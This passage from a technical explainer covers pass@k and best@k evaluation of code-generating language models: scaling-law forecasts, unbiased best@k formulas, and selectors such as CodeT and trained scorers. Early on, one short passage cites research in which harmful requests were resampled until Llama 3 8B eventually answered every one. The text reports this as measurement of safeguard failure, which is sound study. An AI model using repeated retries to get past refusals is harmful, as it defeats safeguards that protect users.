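where a and b are constants to be fitted, both negative when pass@k approaches 100%. Some of the gains along these curves were very large. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems between one sample and 10,000. The fit wasn't always good, and Brown and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs as a poor one.

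This law is puzzling because the chance that all k tries fail on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the decline is exponential on each task and follows a power law only in the average across tasks.

The failures that remain at large k come from the hardest tasks. Suppose the tasks' chances of being solved on a single try are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k tries is then 1/(k+1), or about 9% after 10 tries, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. By then the system has almost certainly solved any task whose chance is well above 1/k, so the remaining failures are mostly tasks with chances around 1/k or lower.

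Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, for large k, the failure rate falls like k^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The more tasks have a tiny chance of success, the smaller b is and the less retries help. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in experiments where researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. The share of requests that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law on that model, because every request eventually worked and there was no group of very hard ones to slow the decline.

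A forecast for large k therefore depends mainly on the tasks with the smallest chances of success, and those chances are the hardest to estimate from a few samples. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize the usual method, which fits a straight line to the measured points on logarithmic axes. The points for different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and they aren't equally precise. A power law may also hold only at values of k larger than the evaluator measured. Some of the straight-line forecasts they tested predicted pass rates above 100%.

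Their alternative models the success chances directly:

1. Count the successes and the runs on each task.
2. Assume that the tasks' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes per task then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution.
3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
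4. Forecast the failure rate at k as B(α, β+k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

When α is 1, the last step simplifies to β/(β+k). A fit with α = 1 and β = 9 has an average pass@1 of 10% and gives a failure rate of 36% at k = 16 and 0.9% at k = 1,000.

Kazdan and colleagues also sample tasks unevenly, always giving the next run to the task with the fewest successes so far. This would bias the subset formula, which needs a fixed n, but the beta-binomial fit allows for different numbers of runs per task. They tested the method on problems with 10,000 samples each, forecasting from a small part of the data. Their forecasts were closer to the measured curve than those of earlier methods at almost every k and sampling budget, though they couldn't easily tell how much of the gain came from the uneven sampling. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by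 Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, takes a similar approach to coding tasks, using results on some tasks to inform the estimates for others.

### What n runs per task leave open

These methods all assume a shape for the distribution of success chances. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, without this assumption, n runs per task determine only the distribution's first n moments, the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Pass@k for k up to n depends only on those averages. Pass@k for larger k also depends on higher moments, which can generally vary even when the first n are fixed.

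For example, suppose a system has a 25% chance of solving each task in one half of benchmark A and a 75% chance of solving each task in the other half. On benchmark B, it has no chance on one-eighth of the tasks, a 50% chance on each task in another three-quarters, and always solves the remaining eighth.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0 successes in 3 runs | 21.9% | 21.9% |
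| Tasks with 1 success | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Tasks with 2 successes | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Tasks with 3 successes | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Pass@3 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Pass@4 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Pass@20 | 99.8% | 87.5% |

With three runs per task, the two benchmarks have the same expected results, so you couldn't tell them apart even with a million tasks. But twenty tries per task would solve nearly everything on A and leave an eighth of B unsolved. A fourth run per task would begin to show the difference.

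To see how much this matters on real benchmarks, Singh and Singh used the 10,000 samples per task published by Brown and colleagues. They calculated what an evaluator with only 16 or 64 runs per task could conclude about failure at k = 1,000, assuming enough tasks to know the distribution of counts exactly.

| Model and benchmark | Failure at k = 1,000, from all samples | Range left open by 16 runs | Range left open by 64 runs |
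|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. With 16 runs, the highest possible failure rate is 1.5 times the lowest on CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the lowest for Llama-3-70B on MATH. These ratios can mislead, because in terms of pass@1,000 the CodeContests range is 27 percentage points wide and the MATH range is less than 8.

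Singh and Singh recommend keeping three kinds of figures separate in a report. For k up to n, the evaluator can report a direct estimate. For larger k, the evaluator should report the range of values consistent with the data. A forecast from a power law or beta-binomial fit can go next to that range, as long as the report names the model and gives its accuracy on held-out runs. The crudest lower bound for larger k is pass@n, because pass@k can't decrease as k grows.

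They also fitted the beta-binomial model to the 64-run data. It overestimated the failure rate at k = 1,000 on MATH and CodeContests by 6% to 43% of their central estimates, and underestimated it on GSM8K by a factor of at least 85. GSM8K has one task that the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other task more than a fifth of the time. A smooth curve fitted to all the tasks can barely account for a single exception like that.

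### What the forecasters can reply

Singh and Singh don't say that forecasts are useless. Kazdan and colleagues checked theirs against thousands of samples that the fit hadn't used, which is the kind of evidence a forecast should have. They also concede the theorem's main point by acknowledging that, even with unlimited data, their method converges on the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not give the true pass@k.

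The forecasters can also argue that the worst cases are contrived. With 16 runs, the ends of the ranges in the table come from hypothetical benchmarks whose tasks have only nine distinct success probabilities, and real tasks vary more than that. This is a fair reply for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks of mixed difficulty, but GSM8K shows that the success probabilities in a real benchmark can also have an unusual distribution.

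The errors of the beta-binomial forecasts look much less serious when measured in points of pass@1,000. The 85-fold error on GSM8K comes to about 0.2 points, and the largest of the four errors, on CodeContests, is about 4 points. Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding whether to retry a bug fix a thousand times, but not for estimating how often a rare harmful output will occur among millions of users, because there the quantity of interest is a safeguard's failure rate.

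The ranges narrow quickly with more runs. In all four cases, 64 runs per task shrank the range at k = 1,000 to almost nothing, assuming the distribution of counts is known exactly. An evaluator with 128 tasks can only estimate that distribution, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sampling the hard tasks more often also helps, but Singh and Singh note that the forecast still depends on the assumed model if this is the only change.

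An evaluator with 64 runs per task can test a forecasting method without generating more samples by fitting it to the first 16 runs and comparing its forecast of pass@64 with the direct estimate. A method that fails this test shouldn't be used to forecast pass@1,000, and even one that passes may be inaccurate at that k if the benchmark contains a few tasks far harder than the rest.

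## Computing best@k from ranked samples

Pass@k depends only on how many candidates in a pool are correct. Best@k also depends on how the selector ranks them, so the evaluator needs both the selector's score and the grader's verdict for every candidate. The basic procedure is:

1. Generate n candidates for each task with the same setup, where n is at least k.
2. Run the selector on every candidate and store the scores.
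3. Draw k of the candidates and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Grade the pick.
5. Average the results over all tasks.

### From one draw to every set of k

Suppose a selector has ranked five candidates for a task, and the ones in second and fourth place are correct. With k = 3 there are ten possible sets, and the procedure above samples one of them. The highest-ranked candidate is correct in three of the ten sets, so a single draw scores either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 46 points. On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the random draws alone give the average score a standard error of about 2 points.

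The evaluator can remove this error at no cost, because the scores and grades already determine the result for all ten sets. Count ranks from the highest score down. The candidate at rank r is the top of a set if the set contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the n − r candidates ranked below it. That happens in C(n−r, k−1) of the C(n, k) sets, so best@k for the task is the sum, over the correct candidates, of

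C(n−r, k−1) / C(n, k)

| Rank by score | Verdict | Sets of three in which it ranks top | Chance of being the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 6 | 60% |
| 2 | correct | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | correct | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 0 | 0% |

Best@3 is 30%. Pass@3 is 90%, because only the set of ranks 1, 3 and 5 has no correct candidate. This selector does worse than a random pick, which is correct 40% of the time (pass@1), because its top-ranked candidate is wrong and appears in six of the ten sets of three.

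The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k formula. Two checks help catch coding errors. The chances in the last column must add up to 100%, and sorting by the verdict instead of the score must give pass@k, which here is 60% + 30% = 90%. For large n, *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) avoids large binomial coefficients by using a recursion. The chance at rank 1 is k/n, and multiplying the chance at rank r by (n−r−k+1)/(n−r) gives the chance at rank r + 1.

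The formula goes back at least to *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. OpenAI ranked each question's answers with one reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) and graded the winner with another, trained on different data. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method as considering every possible subset at once.

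Pan and colleagues instead averaged over 100 random sets for each k. Shah and Li show that averaging over L random sets reduces the variance from drawing to 1/L of its value for a single set, so on 500 tasks like the example the remaining error is about 0.2 points, which is harmless. Pan and colleagues also calculated the variance across the 100 sets, but it isn't a usable error bar because the sets share candidates, and when k equals n there is only one possible set, so the variance is zero. As with pass@k, the standard error should be calculated from the variation of the per-task estimates across tasks.

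### What happens as k grows

One ranked pool gives best@k for every k up to n. For the five candidates above:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Best@k | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

Pass@k can't fall as k grows, but best@k can, because a larger set is more likely to include the wrong candidate that the selector scores highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from three generators and used a reward model to choose among them. For each generator, accuracy peaked at some k and then declined, while the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, so the selector's scores can't show which k to use.

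Some reinforcement learning papers also use "best" for pass@k. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the rank weights after sorting by the true reward, so its "Best-of-k" is pass@k when rewards are right-or-wrong. The "best@32" in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is also pass@k. It helps to check which column a best-of-k function sorts by before reusing it.

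The score that selects a candidate and the grade that evaluates it also need to be separate measurements. If there are no hidden tests and a noisy model judge supplies both, the winner's score will tend to be too high by chance, so reusing it as the grade overstates the winner's quality. Shah and Li collect K scores per candidate, choose a winner with K − 1 of them, grade it with the one left out, and repeat with each score left out in turn. In their simulations, with true quality between 0 and 1, reusing the scores overstated the winner's quality by 0.02 to 0.43, while leaving one out showed no detectable bias. This method evaluates a selector that uses K − 1 scores, so evaluating one that uses all K requires a fresh score for the winner. The left-out score and the fresh score both estimate the judge's average score, which may differ from correctness.

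### Ties and refusals

A selector that counts passed visible tests will give many candidates the same score. Suppose the top two of the five candidates tie, and one of them is the only correct candidate. If the sorting routine lists the correct one first, best@3 is 60%, and if it lists the wrong one first, 30%. For a selector that breaks ties at random, the correct value is 45%, which Shah and Li get by averaging the selection probabilities of the tied ranks. An ordinary sort keeps tied candidates in file order, which can skew the result if someone has already sorted the file by verdict.

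Treating each group of tied candidates as a unit gives the same result. If E candidates score at or below the group's level and L score strictly below it, the pick comes from that group in C(E, k) − C(L, k) of the sets. Dividing by the total number of sets gives the group's chance of supplying the pick, and best@k is the sum over all groups of that chance times the share of the group's members that are correct. Here the top pair has E = 5 and L = 3, so the pick comes from it in 9 sets out of 10, and since half the pair is correct, it contributes 45%. If all five candidates tie, best@3 equals pass@1. A tie-breaking rule such as "take the shortest patch" is part of the selector, and the evaluator should build it into the ranking.

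Some selectors may decline to answer, typically when no candidate scores above a threshold. Best@k usually counts these refusals as failures, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) does. The formula then sums the chances only over correct candidates that clear the threshold. If m candidates fall below it, the selector declines on C(m, k) of the C(n, k) sets. With a threshold between ranks 2 and 3 in the example, the selector is right on 30% of sets, wrong on 60%, and declines on 10%.

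Under this rule, best@1 no longer equals pass@1. Iyengar found that with a single agent run per SWE-bench Verified task, a threshold on a model verifier's score cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there were no other runs to choose from. A team that sends refusals to a human programmer may still prefer the threshold, since a refusal does less harm than a wrong patch. That team needs separate percentages for correct patches, wrong patches and refusals, which best@k alone doesn't give.

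### Selectors that compare candidates

The formula assumes that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates in the set. Voting breaks this assumption. Suppose three of five candidates share one wrong output and the other two share the correct one. A vote among all five ranks the correct pair last, so the formula gives a best@3 of 0%. But three of the ten possible sets of three contain both correct candidates and one wrong one, and in those sets the correct output wins the vote two to one, so the true best@3 is 30%.

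Clustering candidates by their behavior causes the same problem, and so does asking a model to compare them. The evaluator has to rerun the selector on each set of k. Rerunning a vote takes little compute because the outputs are already saved. For a tournament of pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can compare every pair once (120 comparisons for 16 candidates), store the verdicts, and replay the tournament on any set.

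This shortcut doesn't work when a judge reads all k candidates together. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose among three complete agent runs per task, and for some benchmarks the model compared the full transcripts directly. With 16 runs per task and k = 8, there would be 12,870 sets to judge per task, so it is more practical to judge a random sample of sets, or to collect exactly k runs per task on more tasks.

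The same paper has a second "Best@3", in which the judge chooses among three proposed actions at each step of one run. The run produces only one finished candidate, so there is no pass@3 to compare this Best@3 with. The success rate is the pass@1 of the agent and judge treated as a single generator.

### Coverage, hit rate and recovered share

Best@k splits exactly into two factors:

best@k = pass@k × (chance of picking a correct candidate when the set contains one)

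Dividing best@k by pass@k gives the hit rate, the chance of picking a correct candidate when there is at least one. In the five-candidate example it is 30/90, or 33%. Iyengar's method for planning computing budgets treats pass@k and the hit rate separately, because pass@k grows fairly predictably with k and the hit rate doesn't.

The hit rate is easy to misread because its floor isn't zero. Random picking already has a hit rate of pass@1 divided by pass@k, which is 44% in the example, so the selector's 33% is worse than chance. The recovered share corrects for this:

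recovered share = (best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

Random picking scores 0% and an oracle 100%. The example selector scores (30 − 40)/(90 − 40), or −20%.

Tasks that a selector can't affect also don't change the recovered share. In the four-task grid, with pass@1 at 37.5%, best@4 at 50% and pass@4 at 75%, the hit rate is 67% and the recovered share is 33%. Dropping task 1, which every candidate solves, lowers the hit rate to 50% and leaves the recovered share at 33%. A task whose candidates all pass or all fail adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels out of both differences.

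The disadvantage is that the recovered share may depend on very few tasks. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only two of the 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun*, so a selector could gain at most 0.8 points there, and its recovered share would reflect its luck on those two tasks. The evaluator should also calculate the share from the benchmark averages, because for a single task with no mixed results it is zero divided by zero.

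The k = 1, best@k and pass@k scores all have to come from the same pools. Pan and colleagues report 20.6% for k = 1, but they ran that at temperature 0 and their later runs at 0.5. The recovered share of 51% implied by their k = 16 figures (42.8% for pass@k and 32.0% for best@k) is therefore only approximate.

### Does best@k measure the verifier?

Pan and colleagues write that "Best@k evaluates verifier accuracy". This holds when several verifiers choose from the same pools of samples and the same tests grade their picks, because only the verifiers differ. A best@k figure on its own also depends on the generator, so it doesn't measure verifier accuracy alone.

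An example verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, then picks at random among those it accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. Best@5 is 40% with a generator that solves each task 20% of the time and 82% with one that solves each task 60% of the time. The hit rate rises from 60% to 82% and the recovered share from 43% to 55%, although the verifier's error rates are the same. The weaker generator produces more wrong candidates, so a larger share of the accepted ones are wrong.

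The same dependence appears in real data. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's run will succeed. They used it to choose among five runs on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the "lookahead" rows, the critic also chose among four proposed actions at each step. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

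| Generator | Pass@1 | Best@5 | Pass@5 | Hit rate | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | 16.2% | 27.2% | 33.6% | 81% | 63% |
| The same with lookahead | 26.8% | 36.5% | 46.4% | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-4o with lookahead | 27.2% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 83% | 62% |

The critic is the same in every row. Judged by best@5, it looks worst on plain Qwen, even though it recovered the largest share of the possible gain there. The differences in recovered share may be mostly noise, since with 50 tasks, one more correct pick for plain GPT-4o would raise its share by 8 points. But the drop in the second row has a plausible cause, because steering the runs with the critic also raised its scores for failed runs, which makes them harder to reject afterwards.

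A verifier's error rates can also change with the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using a stricter test suite to judge which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues found a related effect in training. A verifier trained only on runs by Claude and GPT models leveled off at about 22% when choosing among runs of their fine-tuned Qwen agent, barely above a single run. Adding the Qwen agent's own runs to the training data raised best@8 to about 27%, though some of that gain may come from the extra data.

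A published hit rate or recovered share therefore applies only to one generator, one set of tasks and one k. Anyone using the verifier with a different model has to measure it again on that model's candidates. Iyengar does this with a labeled pilot, typically 8 to 64 graded samples per task.

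## Choosing a ranking method

Before grading, a selector can rank candidates by the probability that the model gave each program, the results of running the programs, or a score from another model that reads them. These methods differ in how much compute they need and how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k they close. The recovered share of that gap, which is 0% for a random pick and 100% for an oracle, allows a rough comparison between them. Many of the figures come from small open models and short Python problems, because generating and grading hundreds of candidates is practical there.

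### The model's own probability

Ranking by the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens takes almost no extra compute. Chen and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each program and picked the candidate with the highest average. On HumanEval, this gave Codex a best@100 that recovered 17% of the possible gain.

The averaging matters because every logarithm is zero or negative, and adding them up gives longer programs lower scores whether or not they are correct. That probably explains why ranking by the total could do worse than picking at random.

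The Codex result is now mostly of historical interest. Log-probability measures how expected the text is, regardless of what the program does, so it is a poor selector on its own. It can still break ties between candidates that look equally good on stronger evidence, if the model's supplier returns token probabilities.

### Grouping programs by what they do

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that generated huge numbers of programs for each contest problem but could submit only ten. It chose the ten in four steps:

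1. Run every program on the example tests in the problem statement and drop those that fail.
2. Have a separately trained model write new test inputs, without expected outputs.
3. Run the remaining programs on these inputs and group the programs whose outputs are identical.
4. Submit one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on, returning to the first group if there are fewer than ten.

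Filtering on the examples removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands. On about 10% of problems, no program passed the examples. Grouping the remaining programs by their outputs relies on correct programs all giving the same outputs (if the problem has one right answer per input), while wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. Taking one program from each group also avoids using ten submissions on the same mistake.

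AlphaCode's score is the share of problems solved by at least one of ten submissions, or pass@10,n in the pass@k,n notation. It falls between pass@k and best@k. The selector has to cut a huge pool down to ten programs, but only one of them has to be correct, so the score isn't comparable with a best@k figure from a system that gets one submission.

*CodeT* (2022) introduced a method that picks a single program and needs no tests from the user. The model that writes the candidates also writes the tests, including the expected outputs, so some of the tests will be wrong. The method works around this by looking for agreement:

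1. Give the model the function's signature and description and ask only for assert statements, lines of code that check whether a call returns a stated value.
2. Run every candidate on every test.
3. Group the candidates that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Multiply the number of candidates in each group by the number of tests they pass, and pick any candidate from the group with the highest product.

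*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT as a baseline and allowed up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests. It lowered the limit to 100 on longer problems, where tests take more compute to generate.

Suppose a model writes ten candidates and five tests, and test 5 has the wrong expected answer.

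| Group | Candidates | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 |
| Program with the same error as test 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Programs that mishandle hard inputs | 4 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Programs that crash | 2 | none | 0 |

Ranking by the number of passed tests would select the one program that shares the error in test 5. Ranking by group size would select one of the four programs that mishandle hard inputs. Ranking by the product of the two selects a correct program.

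But if seven candidates had mishandled the hard inputs, their group would have scored 14 and ranked first. The method assumes wrong programs rarely agree by chance. It also assumes the programs and the tests are independent samples from the model, so that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in the other more likely.

### How much running the code recovers

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared generated tests with tests supplied with the task. They used Qwen2.5-Coder models on four benchmarks: HumanEval+, the similar MBPP+, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and BigCodeBench (functions that call many software libraries). They graded every chosen solution on separate hidden tests.

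With generated tests, the selector was CodeT. With visible tests, the selector picked the candidate with the highest average log-probability among those that passed every test, or among the whole pool if none did. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 candidates per task, and the recovered shares calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Best@50, generated tests | Best@50, visible tests | Pass@50 | Recovered share, generated / visible |
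|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 45% / 51% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 15% / 82% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 56% / 84% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 29% / 69% |

Visible tests did better on every benchmark, but they were unusually good tests, of a kind programmers seldom have when they want a new function. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+ they were the benchmark's original tests, and on BigCodeBench they came from the same suite as the hidden tests.

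The 56% for LiveCodeBench is approximate because the generated-test result came from separate pools. For a different model on LiveCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues list a best@8 of 37.2% with generated tests and a pass@50 of 35.4%. Best@8 can't exceed pass@50 when both use the same pools and grader, so a recovered share calculated from those two figures would be meaningless.

CodeT's scoring rule mattered most for weak models. With the same 50 candidates and tests on MBPP+, it beat counting passed tests by 6.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 7-billion one. The 0.8-point difference for the 32-billion model was too small to distinguish from zero. On HumanEval+ there was no clear difference at any size, and on LiveCodeBench counting passed tests sometimes did better.

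### Where generated tests fall short

A ranking method can pick a wrong candidate because the pool contains no correct one, because the tests give correct and wrong candidates identical results, or because the scoring rule makes poor use of results that do differ. To separate these causes, Galanti and colleagues used an imaginary selector that relies only on the generated-test results but makes the best possible use of them. Among groups of candidates with identical results, it always picks from the one with the largest share of correct candidates, but it can't distinguish between candidates within that group. If three of the four candidates in the group are correct, it succeeds 75% of the time.

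They applied this to up to 500 candidates per task from the 7-billion model. The pass@500 column is calculated from the gaps they report.

| Benchmark | CodeT | Best possible use of the same results | Pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On HumanEval+, a perfect scoring rule would gain about 4 points, and tests that separated every correct program from every wrong one would gain another 5. On BigCodeBench, such tests would add 18.6 points, more than twice the gain from a perfect scoring rule. No scoring rule can recover those 18.6 points, because correct and wrong programs passed and failed exactly the same tests. On LiveCodeBench, the largest loss occurs before ranking, because 57% of the tasks had no correct candidate in 500 tries.

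CodeT scored no higher with 500 candidates than with 50 on any of the four benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the larger pools come from a separate experiment with its own tasks. The next section explains why gains level off.

Using the stronger 32-billion-parameter model to write tests for the same candidates didn't help much, and CodeT's score changed by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the generated tests miss behavior that would expose some wrong programs. Small test suites may be part of the reason. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 12 usable tests per task on these two benchmarks, while other experiments with CodeT allow 500. More tests would help if the missing cases are missing by chance, but much less if the tests are based on a wrong interpretation of the task.

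### Tests that share the programs' mistake

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created such misunderstandings on purpose. The researchers added a false sentence to each task description, for example that the input list is already sorted, and left the required function and the hidden tests unchanged. As a control, they added a true but irrelevant sentence instead. The model that wrote 64 candidates and the model that wrote the tests both received the same description. The selector picked the candidate that passed the largest share of the generated tests.

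For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the false sentence lowered pass@64 from 90.5% to 84.0% and best@64 from 85.8% to 72.0%. Across eleven combinations of model and benchmark, best@64 fell by 8.4 points on average. About half of that loss came from pools that no longer contained a correct program. The other 4.3 points came from a wider gap between pass@64 and best@64, meaning the selector more often missed a correct program in the pool. The gap widened in all eleven combinations, but the change was individually statistically significant in only four.

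The generated tests show why. With the original HumanEval+ descriptions, 40.6% of the list inputs in the 32-billion model's tests were unsorted. The irrelevant sentence left this almost unchanged at 41.8%, but the false one cut it to 21.8%, so a program that works only on sorted lists faced fewer tests it could fail.

In one task, the selected program stopped at the first even number in a list and treated everything after it as even. No list in the tests exposed this shortcut. Another program in the same pool checked every number but scored lower on the generated tests.

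To check that the tests were responsible, He and colleagues kept the candidates written from the false description and removed the false sentence only from the test writer's instructions. The gap between pass@64 and best@64 shrank by 2.9 points with Qwen-7B writing the tests, 7.9 points with Qwen-32B and 4.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

When the tests were written from the false description, increasing their number from 5 to 30 left the gap unchanged on HumanEval+ and narrowed it by 2.6 points on MBPP. With the original descriptions, the gap never narrowed by more than 2.2 points and showed no steady trend. These results suggest that small test suites aren't the main problem, at least up to 30 tests.

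Evidence from a different source raised best@64 more than additional tests or candidates did. With Qwen-7B on HumanEval+, best@64 was 77.0% when the descriptions included the false sentence. Additional tests from the same writer raised it by 1.0 point, and additional candidates lowered it by 0.4. A model that rated each candidate's robustness without relying on the false premise raised it by 4.7 points. More rounds of this rating brought the total gain to 5.4 points and the score to 82.4%, about what the generated tests had achieved with the original descriptions.

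He et al. planted every false premise themselves and don't estimate how common such premises are in real work. Their selector counted passed tests, but CodeT should be vulnerable too. A shared false belief breaks both of its assumptions, because the programs and tests are no longer independent and many wrong programs make the same mistake. A bug report that blames the wrong part of the code could unintentionally have this effect.

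### Trained scorers

A scorer is a model trained to predict from reading a candidate whether it is correct. It doesn't need tests at the time of use, though it needs them to label its training data. Pan and colleagues built one for agents that fix bugs in real projects:

1. Run agents on training tasks that have tests, and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Train a language model to read the task, the full record of the run and the resulting code change, and to answer yes or no to whether the run succeeded.
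3. For a new candidate, take the model's probabilities for the two answers. The score is the probability of yes divided by the sum of both.
4. Submit the candidate with the highest score.

The scorer was trained on 2,636 runs, half of them successful, from projects that SWE-bench does not use. On SWE-bench Verified, best@8 was 29.8% and pass@8 was 37.8%, a recovered share of 53%. Doubling the pool to k = 16 left the share nearly unchanged at 51%.

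Both shares are approximate because the single-run baseline uses temperature 0 and the later runs use 0.5. The recovered share at k = 16 would be about 56% if a single run at temperature 0.5 solved 18% of tasks, and about 45% if it solved 23%.

Pan and colleagues got better results at k = 8 when they trained the scorer with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, than when they trained the whole model (29.8% against 27.2%). They suggest that LoRA made the scorer less prone to overfitting. With a different agent design on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, a 7-billion-parameter scorer stopped improving results after four candidates, while a 32-billion-parameter one was still improving them at eight and raised the success rate from 19.7% to 26.3%.

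Scorers that only read code miss bugs that running it would expose. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, trained scorers on pairs of correct and incorrect Python programs, then examined the programs that the scorers ranked too highly. Common errors included using Python's ordinary division (/) where the program needs whole-number division (//), and removing items from a list while looping over it. Programs with such errors look almost the same as correct ones. On average, the scorer ranked candidates that failed a small set of tests 65th out of 128, near the middle of the pool.

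### Tests and scorers together

Orlanski and colleagues therefore run a few tests on the programs before scoring them. The table gives best@64 for programs from a 7-billion-parameter generator. The speeds are for CodeContests, where checking a program against every test is slow. Voting here means picking the program text that occurs most often after automatic formatting.

| Selector | CodeContests | HumanEval | Programs checked per second, CodeContests |
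|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 2.6% | 84.2% | 64,778 |
| Scorer only | 6.3% | 81.4% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.1% | 92.5% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then scorer | 18.1% | 90.1% | 66 |
| Every test | 20.7% | 96.0% | 3 |

The tests define which programs are correct, so the last row is pass@64, not the result of a selector that anyone could use in practice. The ten filtering tests come from the same suite, so a correct program always passes them and the filter removes only wrong candidates. A correct program can fail tests written by a model, so a filter built from those would sometimes discard the only correct program.

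Orlanski and colleagues recommend combining tests with the scorer because this is much faster than running the full suite and loses little accuracy. In their table, combining tests with a vote looks at least as attractive. After ten tests, replacing the vote with the scorer gained 0.9 points on CodeContests, lost 2.4 on HumanEval and nearly halved the speed. The scorer added 2.3 points on CodeContests when a 14-billion-parameter model generated the programs. They estimate that checking 100,000 CodeContests programs costs about $0.69 with ten tests and a vote, $1.30 to $2.40 with a scorer added, and $28 with every test.

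The trade-off changes when each test run requires a container with a whole project installed. Orlanski and colleagues expect scorers to be more useful there but tested only single-file programs. R2E-Gym and DeepSWE, two open projects from 2025 that trained bug-fixing agents, put the scorer first. Their workflows are similar, as Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe them:

1. A trained scorer reads the record of every run and keeps the better half.
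2. The project's existing tests show whether a patch has broken anything.
3. Another model writes new tests, and the workflow runs the patches on them.
4. The scores from the first step decide among the patches that remain.

When Han and colleagues reran these workflows with 16 candidates per task on SWE-bench Verified, best@16 was 59.3% for DeepSWE's agent and 46.6% for R2E-Gym's. The better score doesn't show that DeepSWE has a better selector, because the two agents also produce different candidates. Replacing DeepSWE's scorer with any of three others changed its agent's result by at most 1.3 points. R2E-Gym's agent reached its highest score, 49.7%, with DeepSWE's scorer.

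Reading the runs is expensive. Generating 16 candidates with DeepSWE used about 850,000 tokens per task, and checking them used about 1,035,000. LatentSift replaces the first reading with information that the agent's model has already computed. As a language model works, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method saves hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs, then processes each new run as follows:

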